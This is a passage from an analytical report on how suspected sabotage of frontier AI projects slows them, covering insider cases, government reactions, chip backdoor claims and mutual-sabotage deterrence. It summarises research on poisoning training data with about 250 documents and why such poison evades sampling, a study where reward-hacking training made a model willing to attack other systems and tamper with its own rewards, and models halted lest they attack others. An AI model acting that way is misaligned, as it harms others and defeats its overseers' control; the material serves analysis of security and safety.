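RAND's security levels are mainly a guide to preventing theft. Isolated networks and limits on access would also obstruct a saboteur, but a company could keep its finished weights secret and still have trained them on bad data.

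### Suspicion of insiders

OpenAI found a hidden recording device in an executive conference room on 30 September 2026. The FBI believes someone had installed it about two days earlier. OpenAI used its own AI models to identify a suspect, an engineer it had employed since July 2025, and dismissed him. The Straits Times' *FBI arrests Saudi OpenAI engineer over covert recording device, DOJ says* reports his arrest, which the Justice Department announced on 13 October. He has not been convicted, and OpenAI said it had no sign that he had improperly accessed model weights, source code or customer data.

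The discovery does not seem to have delayed training, since OpenAI resumed its paused runs the next day. A microphone behind a television can't change a model, so there was little reason to wait. The company could also examine the device, which let it focus on one person instead of suspecting everyone who used the building. It may have investigated other staff more closely in private.

Less than a week before the arrest became public, OpenAI said it had dismissed three safety researchers for breaking its rules on sensitive information. One of them, Tomek Korbak, said the company told him he was dismissed because of how he communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face attack. The researchers feared that the dismissals had discouraged others from speaking freely about safety. The Associated Press reports that OpenAI disputed their account, denied that the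 dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out, and said it could not do its work "without a high degree of trust".

Nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether it would have dismissed the employees in a calmer year. If their colleagues became more cautious, the company may take longer to learn about faults, because employees who worry about breaking a disclosure rule may ask fewer people for help. No one has measured this effect at OpenAI.

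### When nobody trusts the data

A company that discovers tampering has to decide what else it can still believe. The work depends on what someone may have changed:

| What may have been altered | What the company has to recheck |
|---|---|
| Training data | The data, and every model trained on them |
| Training code | Runs that used it, including the results of old experiments |
| Rewards and scoring | What the model learned from them, and its test results |
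| Model weights | The working copy, saved checkpoints and products built on them |
| Tests and records | Any decision that relied on them |

Data can be the hardest of these to check. In October 2025 Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*. In their experiments, about 250 malicious documents in the training data were enough to make a model produce gibberish in response to a trigger, whether it had 600 million weights or 13 billion. The largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean data as the smallest, so the malicious share was far lower, but the attack still worked. The experiments did not establish whether the same holds for much larger models or for more harmful behaviour.

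So few documents would be very hard to find by sampling. The largest models were trained on about 260 billion tokens, the word fragments that language models process. If that came to 260 million documents of 1,000 tokens each, a random sample would need about 3.1 million documents to have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of the 250. At a minute per document, reading them would take one person about 26 years of working time, and the reader would still have to recognise a malicious document on sight. Companies would use software instead, but software can miss kinds of tampering it wasn't designed to detect.

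Tampering with some of a model's training environments may also change how it behaves outside them. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 flawed RL environments that rewarded cheating. In simulations, the model became willing to attack other systems and tamper with its own rewards, while models without this training misbehaved less. Engineers who found a few altered environments would therefore have to test much more than the tasks in those environments. However, a saboteur who altered only two or three environments, rather than 80, might have no noticeable effect.

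How much training the company repeats depends on how precisely it can date the tampering. Suppose someone alters the data on day 60 of a 90-day run and the engineers notice on day 70. If they know when the tampering happened, they can return to a checkpoint from day 60 and repeat ten days. If they trust only the data they started with, they have to repeat all 70. The extra 60 days are indirect delay, because the attack spoiled only ten days of work and the engineers discarded the rest out of doubt. Operators at Natanz shut down working centrifuges for much the same reason.

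The company can avoid some of this delay by continuing the training run while it investigates. Suppose checking the data takes 14 days. If the data turn out to be clean, stopping the run has lost the company 14 days that it would have kept by continuing. If the data turn out to be bad, it has to go back to the same checkpoint whether or not it stopped, so continuing wastes computing but no extra time. A company that fears only a spoiled result should therefore usually keep training. OpenAI and Anthropic could not do this safely in 2026, because their models might have attacked someone else during the investigation. Their halts may be a poor guide to how long a company would stop if it suspected bad data in a harmless model.

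A finished model is harder to set aside if the company already uses it to write code and run experiments. According to UNN, METR found in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with the help of AI. If AI doubles the speed of research, a company that withdraws its models for a month makes only half the progress it would have made with them. It could lose less by switching to an older model that it still trusts. But it might also have to review code that the suspect model wrote, some of which may have been used to train the next model.

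Good records make these doubts faster to settle. A company can compute a short fingerprint of each file, which changes if anyone alters the file, and keep the fingerprints where an intruder can't reach them. Engineers can then compare fingerprints to find out, perhaps within hours, which files changed and when. This won't catch a document that was already malicious when the company collected it, so someone would still have to check the original data.

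## How would governments and chip buyers react to suspected sabotage of AI?

A government that suspects sabotage can do things no company can, such as stop researchers from leaving the country or ban a foreign supplier. There is no public case of one state sabotaging another's frontier AI project, so the best evidence is how the United States and China have reacted to spies, leaks and suppliers they distrust.

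### Clearing the staff

The United States could take over frontier AI work, or leave companies to do it under government guard. Either way, the people closest to the models would probably need security clearances, and would have to work in secure rooms without phones or internet access.

In late 2024 the fastest 90% of new top-secret clearances took about eight months on average, according to the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, which does most of the checks. The agency has since cut its backlog, so the wait may now be shorter. The wait causes little delay if people can keep working. But if the government locked out everyone without a clearance, the project would halt for several months, longer than any of the AI companies' halts in 2026. Officials would then have a strong reason to make exceptions. In July 1943 General Groves ordered the army to clear Robert Oppenheimer at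 once, over security officers' objections, because he considered him essential to the Manhattan Project.

Citizenship is a harder obstacle, because a foreign national can't normally get a top-secret clearance. MacroPolo, a think tank that studied China's economy, looked at the backgrounds of researchers who had papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2022. Of those at American institutions, 38 per cent had taken their first degree in China and 37 per cent in the United States. These figures overstate how many people a citizenship rule would exclude, since many immigrants later become citizens. But if foreign nationals did a fifth of a project's research and nobody could take over their work, excluding them would slow the project by a fifth. The delay would be shorter if colleagues could cover for them, and longer if only they understood a vital method.

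The Manhattan Project had no such rule. In 1940 an army intelligence report advised against giving secret work to Enrico Fermi, whom it called a Fascist, or to Leo Szilard, a Jewish refugee whom it called pro-German. The project employed both. Fermi was still an Italian citizen when he started the first reactor in December 1942, almost a year after Italy and the United States went to war.

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department began to require a licence before any foreign person, even one inside the United States, could get access to Claude Mythos 5 or Fable 5, two of Anthropic's models, according to *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (Khawam and Schnabel, 2026). Khawam and Schnabel want companies to vet people by the risk each one poses, so that the companies can keep recruiting abroad.

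American export rules normally treat permanent residents like citizens. According to Mint's *AI national security threat*, the OpenAI engineer charged over the hidden recorder is a Saudi citizen with permanent residence, so a typical licence rule would not have covered him. Mint also mentions a former Google engineer convicted in January of stealing AI trade secrets to benefit China. Officials therefore have reason to worry about insiders, but nationality is a crude way to identify those who pose a threat.

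Excluding people can also help a rival. Simon (2026), in a brief for the Quincy Institute, argues that excluding people by nationality causes "strategic self-harm" by shrinking American research and pushing talent elsewhere. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) points out that researchers refused federal money on security grounds may take their ideas to another funder. The best-known example is Qian Xuesen, a rocket scientist at the California Institute of Technology. The government withdrew his clearance in 1950 because it suspected, but never proved, that he was a communist. It kept him in the country for five years and then let him go to China, where he led the development of its missiles. Few scientists matter that much, but the surveys done after the China Initiative suggest that suspicion makes many others think of leaving.

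So far the American response to spying at AI companies has been milder. After the OpenAI arrest, the advocacy group Humans First called for more federal oversight of the companies and their foreign staff. Jay Clayton, who chairs the White House's Super Intelligence Force, called espionage a reality but did not say a state was behind the case, according to Asianet Newsable's *Corporate, State Espionage Are ‘Realities’ Of The AI Race*. At its first meeting, the force set up committees on incident reporting, critical infrastructure and law enforcement. Companies have meanwhile hired staff from US intelligence agencies (Constantin, 2026, *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*).

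### One project or several

In *Situational Awareness* (2024), the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted that the government would end up running a single AI project. He accepted that strict security would slow research, by 10 per cent in his example. He argued that no company would accept this slowdown on its own, because its competitors would overtake it. But he thought the country would be better off advancing at 90 per cent of full speed than letting a rival steal everything.

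Critics doubt that a single project would be fast. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought, gives reasons on both sides. One project could pool the country's chips and researchers, but it would lose the pressure of competition and might become bureaucratic.

Indirect delay is a further reason to prefer several projects. If a scare stops the leading company for two months while a competitor three weeks behind carries on, the country loses only about three weeks, rather than the two months it would lose with a single project. This advantage disappears if officials respond to an attack on one company by stopping every company, as the Department of Energy did when it halted work with classified disks at every site after the scare at Los Alamos.

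### China's limits on its own researchers

In March 2025 Chinese authorities advised AI executives not to travel to the United States, for fear of leaks, theft and poaching of staff, according to The Decoder's *China reportedly now requires top AI researchers to get permission*. By May 2026 the people who needed approval to go abroad included founders, researchers and executives at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek, according to The Straits Times' *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*, a Bloomberg report based on anonymous sources. Officials chose them for their importance to the country as well as their seniority. In September Beijing began to require approval for the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives too, according to InternetUA's summary of a later Bloomberg report.

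Separate border rules that took effect on 15 September allow the authorities to stop citizens from leaving the country if they break technology export rules in a way that endangers industrial or technological security. According to ETV Bharat's *China Can Block Citizens From Leaving The Country Over National Security* (2026), officials need not tell people about a ban if doing so could harm national security or a criminal investigation. The Thaiger (2026), a Thai news site, notes that under these rules a person's occupation or skill is not enough to justify a ban. The approvals that AI researchers need seem to be based instead on lists that the government has not published.

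It is unclear how much any of this slows research. Researchers who miss a conference lose some useful conversations, but they can still read the papers, and most of their close colleagues work in the same company. The limits may even save time by keeping staff from leaving. Toby Walsh, an AI expert at the University of New South Wales, said in Information Age's *China restricts travel of AI experts amid tech war* that American companies were offering salaries in the tens or hundreds of millions of dollars. The harm may come later. Bloomberg reported that the limits could make it harder to recruit, and that engineers with global ambitions may go abroad earlier in their careers, presumably before officials think them important enough to list.

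China has also purged military bodies that depend on technical work, though the official reason was corruption. From 2023 it removed commanders of the Rocket Force, which runs its land-based nuclear missiles, along with two defence ministers and several heads of state arms companies. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute found that arms revenue at China's largest arms companies fell by 10 per cent in 2024, and blamed corruption inquiries that had led officials to postpone or cancel major contracts. At Norinco, which makes tanks and artillery, arms revenue fell by 31 per cent. These figures suggest that a purge can disrupt a technical industry within a year or two. But revenue depends on what the army buys, so it is a poor measure of how fast engineers were working, and some of the cancelled contracts may have been bad ones. No comparable purge at a Chinese AI company is publicly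 known.

### The H20 and its alleged backdoors

The American company Nvidia designed the H20 chip for China, making it weak enough to comply with US export controls. The US government blocked its sale in April 2025 and agreed in July to allow it again. On 31 July, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors, hidden features that would let an outsider track a chip or shut it down. The regulator published no technical evidence, but cited American lawmakers who wanted tracking in exported chips and unnamed American experts who had supposedly said that Nvidia already had the technology.

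Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors that would let anyone access or control them. A few days later, its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that such backdoors would be a gift to hackers.

The regulator's suspicion had some basis. A bill in Congress would have required exported chips to report their location, and Reuters reported that August that American officials had hidden trackers in some shipments of AI servers to catch smugglers. But the trackers do not show that anyone can switch off the chips.

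Pressure on Chinese buyers grew over the next few months. In August officials urged companies to avoid the H20, especially for government work, according to Bloomberg. In September the *Financial Times* reported that the regulator had told companies including ByteDance and Alibaba to stop testing and ordering another Nvidia chip made for China, the RTX Pro 6000D. Reuters reported in November that new state-funded data centres had to use domestic AI chips, and those less than 30 per cent complete had to remove foreign chips.

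That December, President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200, a much more powerful chip. The News International's *How one executive's alleged exposure to foreign intelligence* mentions reports that the chips would first go through security checks in the United States. Those checks are unlikely to reassure a suspicious buyer, because the sabotaged vacuum pumps that reached Iran had passed through American laboratories.

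Beijing held back most purchases at first, then began to relent. In July 2026 it was considering letting companies buy about 200,000 H200s, less than half of what they had asked for (Zafar, 2026, *China Weighs Reversing Its Own NVIDIA Ban*). In September it signalled that some companies might also buy a new Nvidia chip for high-end professional computers. *China Weighs Allowing Purchases of New Nvidia Chips by ByteDance, Alibaba* (Liu) reports that Chinese AI companies were struggling to find enough computing power to run their chatbots and agents.

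Until then, Chinese companies could also rent Nvidia chips in other countries. According to Singh, in *Nvidia chip sellers warn neoclouds against serving Chinese firms*, a US rule in force since 19 November 2026 requires many overseas data centres to get a licence before providing significant amounts of advanced computing to Chinese companies. Some chip sellers have gone further and told data centres to take no Chinese customers.

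American officials are suspicious of Nvidia's dealings with China. In November Nvidia's board began investigating whether a foreign intelligence effort had targeted the company's co-founder, Jensen Huang. Hindustan Times' *How Jensen Huang’s Affair Spiraled Into a National Security Nightmare* reports that the board had no reason to believe that anyone had compromised the company's secrets, and that several members of Congress from both parties hoped to pass aggressive limits on chip exports. Such limits would delay Chinese buyers far more than Nvidia's engineers.

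### Fear or industrial policy?

A government that fears backdoors in chips would probably keep them out of its most sensitive computers first, and a shortage probably wouldn't make it trust them. A government trying to help its own chip makers would probably restrict competing chips, then ease the restrictions if domestic makers couldn't meet demand.

China's actions fit both security fears and industrial policy, but industrial policy explains more of them. The warning about the H20 fits security fears, because it focused on government work. But the *Financial Times* reported that regulators had acted against the RTX Pro 6000D after concluding that domestic chips were as good, and Beijing became more willing to accept Nvidia chips in 2026, when Chinese companies ran short. Trump has said that Beijing refused the H200 because "they want to develop their own". Pride may also have played a part,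 as Chinese officials reportedly took offence in July 2025 when the American commerce secretary spoke of getting Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology.

Some Chinese buyers seem to have little fear of Nvidia's chips. CNA's *Chinese university bought advanced Nvidia chips despite US curbs* describes procurement notices from Northwestern Polytechnical University, which does defence research. Its cybersecurity school bought two H200s in September 2026, and its management school bought two more in October. China had accused the US National Security Agency of hacking the university in 2022, so it had more reason than most buyers to distrust American hardware. But four chips is a very small purchase, and the cybersecurity school may have bought its two to examine them.

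Some buyers will pay a great deal for Nvidia chips. A rack of B300 chips sold for about $2.8 million in China, against $600,000 elsewhere, according to Udinmwen (2026), in *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*. The high price mostly reflects American export controls, but buyers would not pay it if they expected sabotage. They might still underestimate the danger to China, because a company can replace a few dead chips, while the government has to worry about someone disabling thousands in a crisis.

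### What did domestic chips cost in time?

The best evidence of how long switching chips can delay a project is a *Financial Times* report of August 2025 about DeepSeek. After the company's success that January, officials encouraged it to train its next model on chips made by the Chinese company Huawei. The training kept running into technical problems, even after Huawei sent engineers to help, so DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips for training and used Huawei's only for running the model. The model had been due in May, so it was about three months late when the report appeared. Slow preparation of the training data caused part of the delay, so three months is only a rough estimate of the delay from a failed switch. Officials had encouraged this switch before the regulator accused Nvidia of backdoors, but the estimate applies whatever the motive.

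That cost should fall considerably as engineers learn to use the new chips. By May 2026 Chinese makers held 41 per cent of the domestic market for AI chips, according to figures from the research firm IDC, quoted by The Decoder. *China's AI chip buyers turn from Nvidia to local suppliers* (Li, 2026) describes a further shift that July.

Slower or scarcer chips can also slow AI development over the long term. If domestic chips give a company 80 per cent of the computing power it would otherwise have, a 90-day training run that uses all the company's computing power takes about 112 days. But a company can protect its training runs by serving fewer users, and Liu's report describes a shortage of computing power for chatbots and agents, not for training. Distrust might therefore lead to lost customers before it delays a new model.

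The effect of Beijing's caution is also hard to separate from that of American export controls, just as the effect of sabotage in Iran is hard to separate from that of sanctions. China could not have bought Nvidia's best chips anyway, so its own restrictions set it back only by the difference between the chips it turned down and the ones it used instead.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

A government can also come to distrust a domestic supplier. Anthropic did not allow the Pentagon to use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous lethal weapons, while the Pentagon insisted on using it for any lawful purpose. Negotiations broke down, and on 27 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk. President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using its products. Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation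 Was Unlawful Retaliation* notes that officials had historically reserved this label for foreign adversaries.

The Pentagon said it feared that Anthropic might alter Claude to refuse work, perhaps in the middle of an operation. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) summarises the evidence, which was that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency and that Anthropic had said a possible operation would break its terms of use. Both were open refusals, whereas a saboteur would have let the Pentagon think the model was working normally.

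Two courts have ruled, under different laws, on the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in California called it "illegal and baseless" and found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it in public. Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* quotes her finding that officials had no "articulable basis" for believing the company would sabotage its model. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation by two votes to one. The majority held that the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act did not require the Pentagon to show that Anthropic meant harm, so a reasonable fear that Claude would be unreliable was enough. The dissenting judge thought the law required malicious intent.

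Both rulings stand for now. The Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and out of the work contractors do for it, but ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) notes that the September ruling does not ban Anthropic's products from the rest of the government. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to agree to a rehearing because it has reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018.

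The Pentagon and its contractors probably accounted for most of the lost time, because they had to remove Claude and test whatever replaced it. No public estimate exists of how long that took. Trump's order gave the Pentagon six months to stop using the model, which suggests that officials did not think sabotage was imminent. Anthropic may have lost customers and its managers' time, but it released new models that June.

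### How far this resembles Iran

| Reaction | Iran | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controls on staff | Interviews, less access to information | Licences for foreigners to get some models | Approval for travel abroad |
| Treatment of suspects | Prison, executions | Dismissal, prosecution | Bans on leaving the country |
| Distrust of suppliers | Inspecting imports, making its own parts | Barring Claude from Pentagon work | Pressure to avoid Nvidia chips |
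| Main limits on the reaction | Need for foreign parts | Courts, other employers | Shortage of domestic chips |

China's treatment of Nvidia is the closest match to Iran's behaviour. Both countries had reason to suspect American interference with imported equipment, both wanted to make their own, and both kept buying some foreign goods because they needed them. But China has a large chip industry, so it can refuse more imports than Iran could. Suspicion therefore does less harm to China, but officials can also act on weak evidence more easily.

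Unlike Iran's centrifuge designers, American AI researchers who resent searches or interviews can move to another company, perhaps within weeks. Companies therefore have a reason to keep their security tolerable. If a researcher does leave, the project loses their skills, but the country usually keeps them. A single government project would weaken this limit on the harm from security measures, because researchers would have fewer places to go. China's travel rules also weaken it, since researchers can still change employers at home but may not be able to leave the country.

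Courts limit what American officials can do, but they can't prevent a sudden disruption. Judge Lin temporarily blocked the measures before her on 26 March, a month after Hegseth's announcement, and took five more months to reach her main ruling. Judges also tend to defer to the government on national security. In a case where nobody had shown any sabotage, the appeals court in Washington said it should resolve doubts about the law in the government's favour because national security was at stake. The court would probably defer even more after a real attack on an AI project.

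## Could a rival count on such delay against a fast AI project?

One well-known proposal for keeping the peace during an AI race relies on sabotage. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that no great power would let another build superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks. If a state made an aggressive bid for dominance through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project before it succeeded, and states that expected this would hold back. The paper calls this mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM).

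MAIM's name echoes mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off of the Cold War, but under MAIM a state attacks first instead of in retaliation. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM with American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. The clearest trigger they name is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research with no people involved, each generation designing the next.

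Covert sabotage is a low step on their ladder of threats. A rival might start by secretly degrading training runs, move on to open cyber-attacks, then strike data centres or power supplies, and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI. If a small hidden attack could make the target waste months reacting to it, the rival might never need to escalate.

### Threats and self-doubt

A threat deters only if the target knows about it. The game analysed by Vićić and colleagues suggests that hidden attacks cause little self-doubt in a target that expects them. To cause delay, MAIM therefore has to rely mainly on suspicion and the security measures it leads to.

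Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM works even if nobody can prove who carried out an attack. That is plausible, but the target must at least realise that it was attacked. They also suggest that a state could learn from early, limited attacks that it has crossed a line, but it would not learn this if engineers mistook the attacks for software faults.

Hendrycks and colleagues expect security measures to slow a project down. They think protecting one against a superpower could take years and would hamper its work. Hendrycks and Khoja add that a state determined to race would have to pay for this protection even if no sabotage took place, leaving less for research.

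But they also advise states not to harden their projects heavily, because rivals might see that as a serious escalation. A target that follows this advice loses little speed and remains easy to sabotage. Hardening would slow the target but also make it harder to sabotage, so the more delay a rival gets from the target's precautions, the less it can rely on the attack it is threatening.

### What rivals can see

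A rival has to know when to attack and, afterwards, whether the attack worked. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold doubts that the United States or China could follow the other's progress closely enough. Intelligence agencies can count chips and data centres, but better algorithms may matter as much and are harder to spot. DeepSeek's R1 model surprised senior American policymakers in January 2025. Arnold also expects advances to come suddenly and across many laboratories, and each side to hide its work and perhaps put out false information to look further behind than it is. A state could sabotage a harmless project by mistake, or do nothing while its rival pulled ahead.

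In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney point out that AI development has no event as unmistakable as a missile launch. The leader could advance in small steps, none alarming enough to justify an attack. In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a RAND commentary, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) raise the danger of premature attacks based on poor intelligence. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, quotes their warning that each side would study the other "with an intensity verging on paranoia".

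Hendrycks and Khoja reply that these dangers come from any race to superintelligence, whether or not states adopt MAIM. They say most projections allow months to years between the start of a recursion and superintelligence, which would give rivals time to act. They also think vague limits can deter. No enemy has shut down the American power grid with a cyber-attack, although the United States has never specified which attacks would bring retaliation. Inspections could make the limits clearer over time. However, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Refining MAIM* (2025) calls part of this plan circular. The threat of sabotage is supposed to persuade states to accept inspections, but without inspections it is hard to know when to carry out the threat.

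The reply also concerns only the timing of an attack. A rival that wants indirect delay has to judge how much the target is slowing itself down, which is much harder. Satellite images can show a ruined data centre, but not how many weeks researchers spend waiting for permissions or rechecking data. Outsiders still disagree about how long Stuxnet delayed Iran, even though inspectors regularly counted the centrifuges, and nobody makes such counts at an AI company for a foreign government.

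### Delay and denial

MIRI distinguishes deterrence by denial, which persuades a state that its project will fail, from deterrence by punishment, which persuades it that success will bring too much harm elsewhere. Sabotage of an AI project is meant to deter by denial, but MIRI thinks it would probably only delay the project. Developers track a model's performance closely during training, so they would probably notice interference and could return to an earlier checkpoint. A delay may not persuade a state to give up if it hopes for world dominance or fears that its rival will achieve it.

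Exercises in which players act as governments give this view some support. David Abecassis, who wrote the MIRI essay, reports that the American and Chinese sides have often covertly sabotaged each other's AI projects. Both then continued at reduced speed, and he had yet to see sabotage or even missile strikes halt development. He admits the sample is small. The players and referees also had to invent how much each attack would slow the work, so the results reflect what informed people expect rather than measured delays.

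Rehman and colleagues argue that a state loses its AI programme whether it gives in to the threat or suffers the attack, so it may as well keep going and hope that the attack fails. Mazarr adds that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons.

Indirect delay helps with Mazarr's objection but not with the others. A saboteur doesn't have to reach hundreds of sites if managers close them all after finding tampering at one, as the Department of Energy did with its classified disks in 2004. But a project that stops for three months to investigate and then resumes has only been delayed. The target also decides how long to stop, and a government that believes its survival is at stake has a strong reason to keep the stop short.

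Attackers also have to consider retaliation. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyber-attack. That is a reason to choose small, deniable sabotage, which is less likely to start a war than a missile strike. But an attacker limited to small sabotage depends even more on the target overreacting.

Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, puts rough numbers on the whole proposal. He gives a 70 per cent chance that China would expect superintelligence in American hands to leave it nearly powerless. He puts the chance that Chinese attacks would then delay American AI by at least six months at 60 per cent, and the chance that the United States would back down after such a delay at another 60 per cent. Multiplying these gives about a 25 per cent chance that all three would happen. His estimate covers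 everything from cyber-attacks to missile strikes, and he doesn't separate physical damage from the target's reaction. It is also a personal judgement that doesn't draw on data about past attacks.

### The arithmetic of a race

By the formula for security drag, a 10 per cent drag would delay a project with 12 months of full-speed work left by 1.3 months, and a 30 per cent drag would delay it by 5.1 months. Security would have to cut the project's speed by a third to cause Delaney's six-month delay through drag alone. The rough figure for the drag from OpenAI's monitoring rules was 9 per cent.

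Whether such losses matter depends on how far behind the rival is. In 2025 Wildeford and Delaney put China about six months behind the United States. A 10 per cent drag would use up less than a quarter of that lead, and a 30 per cent drag most of it. The leading American companies are much closer together. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September 2026, and OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra two days later. Artificial Analysis, which ranks models by their combined results on many tests, gave them the same score that month. A loss of 1.3 months could therefore put either company behind the other, but China would gain little if the other company continued at full speed.

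The effect of a delay also depends on how fast AI improves. METR measures the length of task, in hours of a skilled person's work, that a model can complete half the time. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR estimated that this length had doubled every 89 days since 2024. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) gives roughly four months. If the length doubles every four months, a competitor that avoided a 1.3-month delay could handle tasks about a quarter longer than the delayed project could. If the delay were 5.1 months, the competitor's tasks could be nearly two and a half times as long. But METR considers its measurements unreliable above 16 hours, which the strongest models had reached by the spring, so nobody knows whether the trend has continued.

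These comparisons assume that the rival loses no time itself. Suppose that the leader has *T* months of full-speed work left and the rival has *g* months more. If security takes a fraction *d* of the leader's speed and *r* of the rival's, the leader will finish ahead by:

(*T* + *g*) / (1 − *r*) − *T* / (1 − *d*)

With 12 months of work left for the leader and 18 for the rival, this gives:

| Drag on the leader | Drag on the rival | Leader's final lead |
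|---|---|---|
| None | None | 6.0 months |
| 10% | None | 4.7 months |
| 30% | None | 0.9 months |
| 30% | 10% | 2.9 months |
| 10% | 10% | 6.7 months |
| 30% | 30% | 8.6 months |
| 10% | 30% | 12.4 months |

If both sides slow down by the same proportion, the rival is still six months of full-speed work behind, but that work now takes longer, so the lead grows in calendar time. Delay helps the rival catch up only if the other project slows down more. Similarly, if both sides stop work for two months, the lead stays the same.

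An attacker would probably have trouble confining the delay to its rival. A government that sabotages its rival has good reason to expect sabotage in return, and to start vetting its own staff and checking its own chips. But the added delay may not be equal on both sides. AI Frontiers describes security at American laboratories as lax, and Chinese companies as harder to infiltrate. If Chinese projects already bear much of the delay that security measures cause, mutual suspicion would slow American projects more.

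Delaying both countries equally doesn't help a government whose main aim is to overtake its rival, but it can still be useful to one that mainly wants more time. If both countries reach superintelligence three months later, diplomats have three more months to negotiate, and researchers have longer to learn how to control it. Hendrycks and Khoja value this extra time because they hope MAIM will hold until states can agree on better arrangements.

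### Losing the view inside

Security measures that slow a target also keep out spies. If the target changes its passwords, isolates its networks and dismisses staff it suspects, the attacker may lose the access it used for the sabotage and any it used for other purposes. After attacks on its plants, Iran built inside a mountain and kept inspectors out. An AI company can hide what it is computing in a large data centre, even though the building itself is hard to hide.

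The loss would be greatest for a rival that could otherwise have stolen the finished model. Wildeford and Delaney thought in 2025 that China very likely could steal one if it wanted to. Suppose the leader needs 12 months to finish, and the rival would need 18 to build its own model but could have a stolen copy working two weeks after the leader finished. If the rival stays quiet and steals the model, it has a working copy after about 12.5 months. If it sabotages the project instead, and the leader responds with security that stops the theft but slows its own work by 10 per cent, the leader finishes after 13.3 months and the rival after 18. The sabotage has then delayed the leader by 1.3 months and the rival by about 5.5.

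Sabotage might still be worthwhile if the rival had no hope of stealing the model or lacked the chips to run a stolen one. Russia may be in that position, since Delaney doubts that it can compete in AI any other way. But a government with good access inside another country's project has a reason not to risk that access for a few weeks' delay.

The loss of access also makes MAIM less stable, because states that can see less are more likely to misjudge each other. Delaney therefore suggests that people who prefer MAIM to a race should oppose RAND's fifth security level, which would keep out the most capable states. People who prefer that the United States race ahead would instead want to protect the data centres to that level before anyone attacked.

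### Precautions taken in advance

An attack causes much less indirect delay if the target has already tightened its security. The target doesn't need to introduce vetting rules it already has, and if it keeps good records, its engineers may need hours instead of weeks to find what changed. Security rules planned before an attack are also likely to interrupt less work than rules written in a panic, because managers have time to test them and decide which jobs must continue.

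Several strategists now recommend such preparation. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes making America's AI industry more resilient to deter attacks and avoid interruptions. Mazarr proposes hiding and dispersing parts of the industry, strengthening its defences and adding spare capacity. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, recommends threatening specific penalties, such as economic sanctions, against states that steal or sabotage American AI. It suggests a short public warning backed by a detailed and largely secret plan.

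Some of these measures, such as a spare data centre, would cost money without slowing researchers down. Others, such as making researchers wait for permits, would slow work every day, so a company that expects no attack for two years would lose time to them throughout that period.

Defenders of MAIM can credit the threat with that lost time, since Hendrycks and Khoja say protection would burden a racing state even without an attack. But a rival can take credit only for the delay its own threat caused. AI companies also have to protect themselves from thieves and from their own models. No foreign attack caused the halts of 2026, so OpenAI and Anthropic would probably have adopted many of the same rules without foreign threats.

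### Making up time by cutting safety work

A company that has lost time to security may try to recover it by doing less safety work. Suppose that a project devotes 80 per cent of its effort to making its model more capable and 20 per cent to making it safe. If security measures slow all work by 10 per cent, capability work falls from 80 units to 72. If managers then halve safety's share of the effort, capability work rises to 81 units, slightly more than before the attack, while safety work ends up at 9 units, down from 20. The attacker gains no time, and the project becomes more dangerous. This example assumes that people and chips can switch easily between the two kinds of work, which is only partly true.

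The attacker would face that danger too. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) warns that a race to build human-level AI first could drive competitors to keep lowering their safety standards, and that people could lose control of the resulting AI. Delaney notes that a superintelligence that escaped American control would be no better for China than one the United States controlled.

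So far the evidence for such cuts is mixed. OpenAI put safety research first when it restored its systems in August 2026, but UNN attributed Anthropic's short wait before using new models in research partly to competition. Rendall and colleagues say that China does not yet seem determined to race to superintelligence, and a leader that feels less pursued has less reason to cut corners.

### When weeks matter

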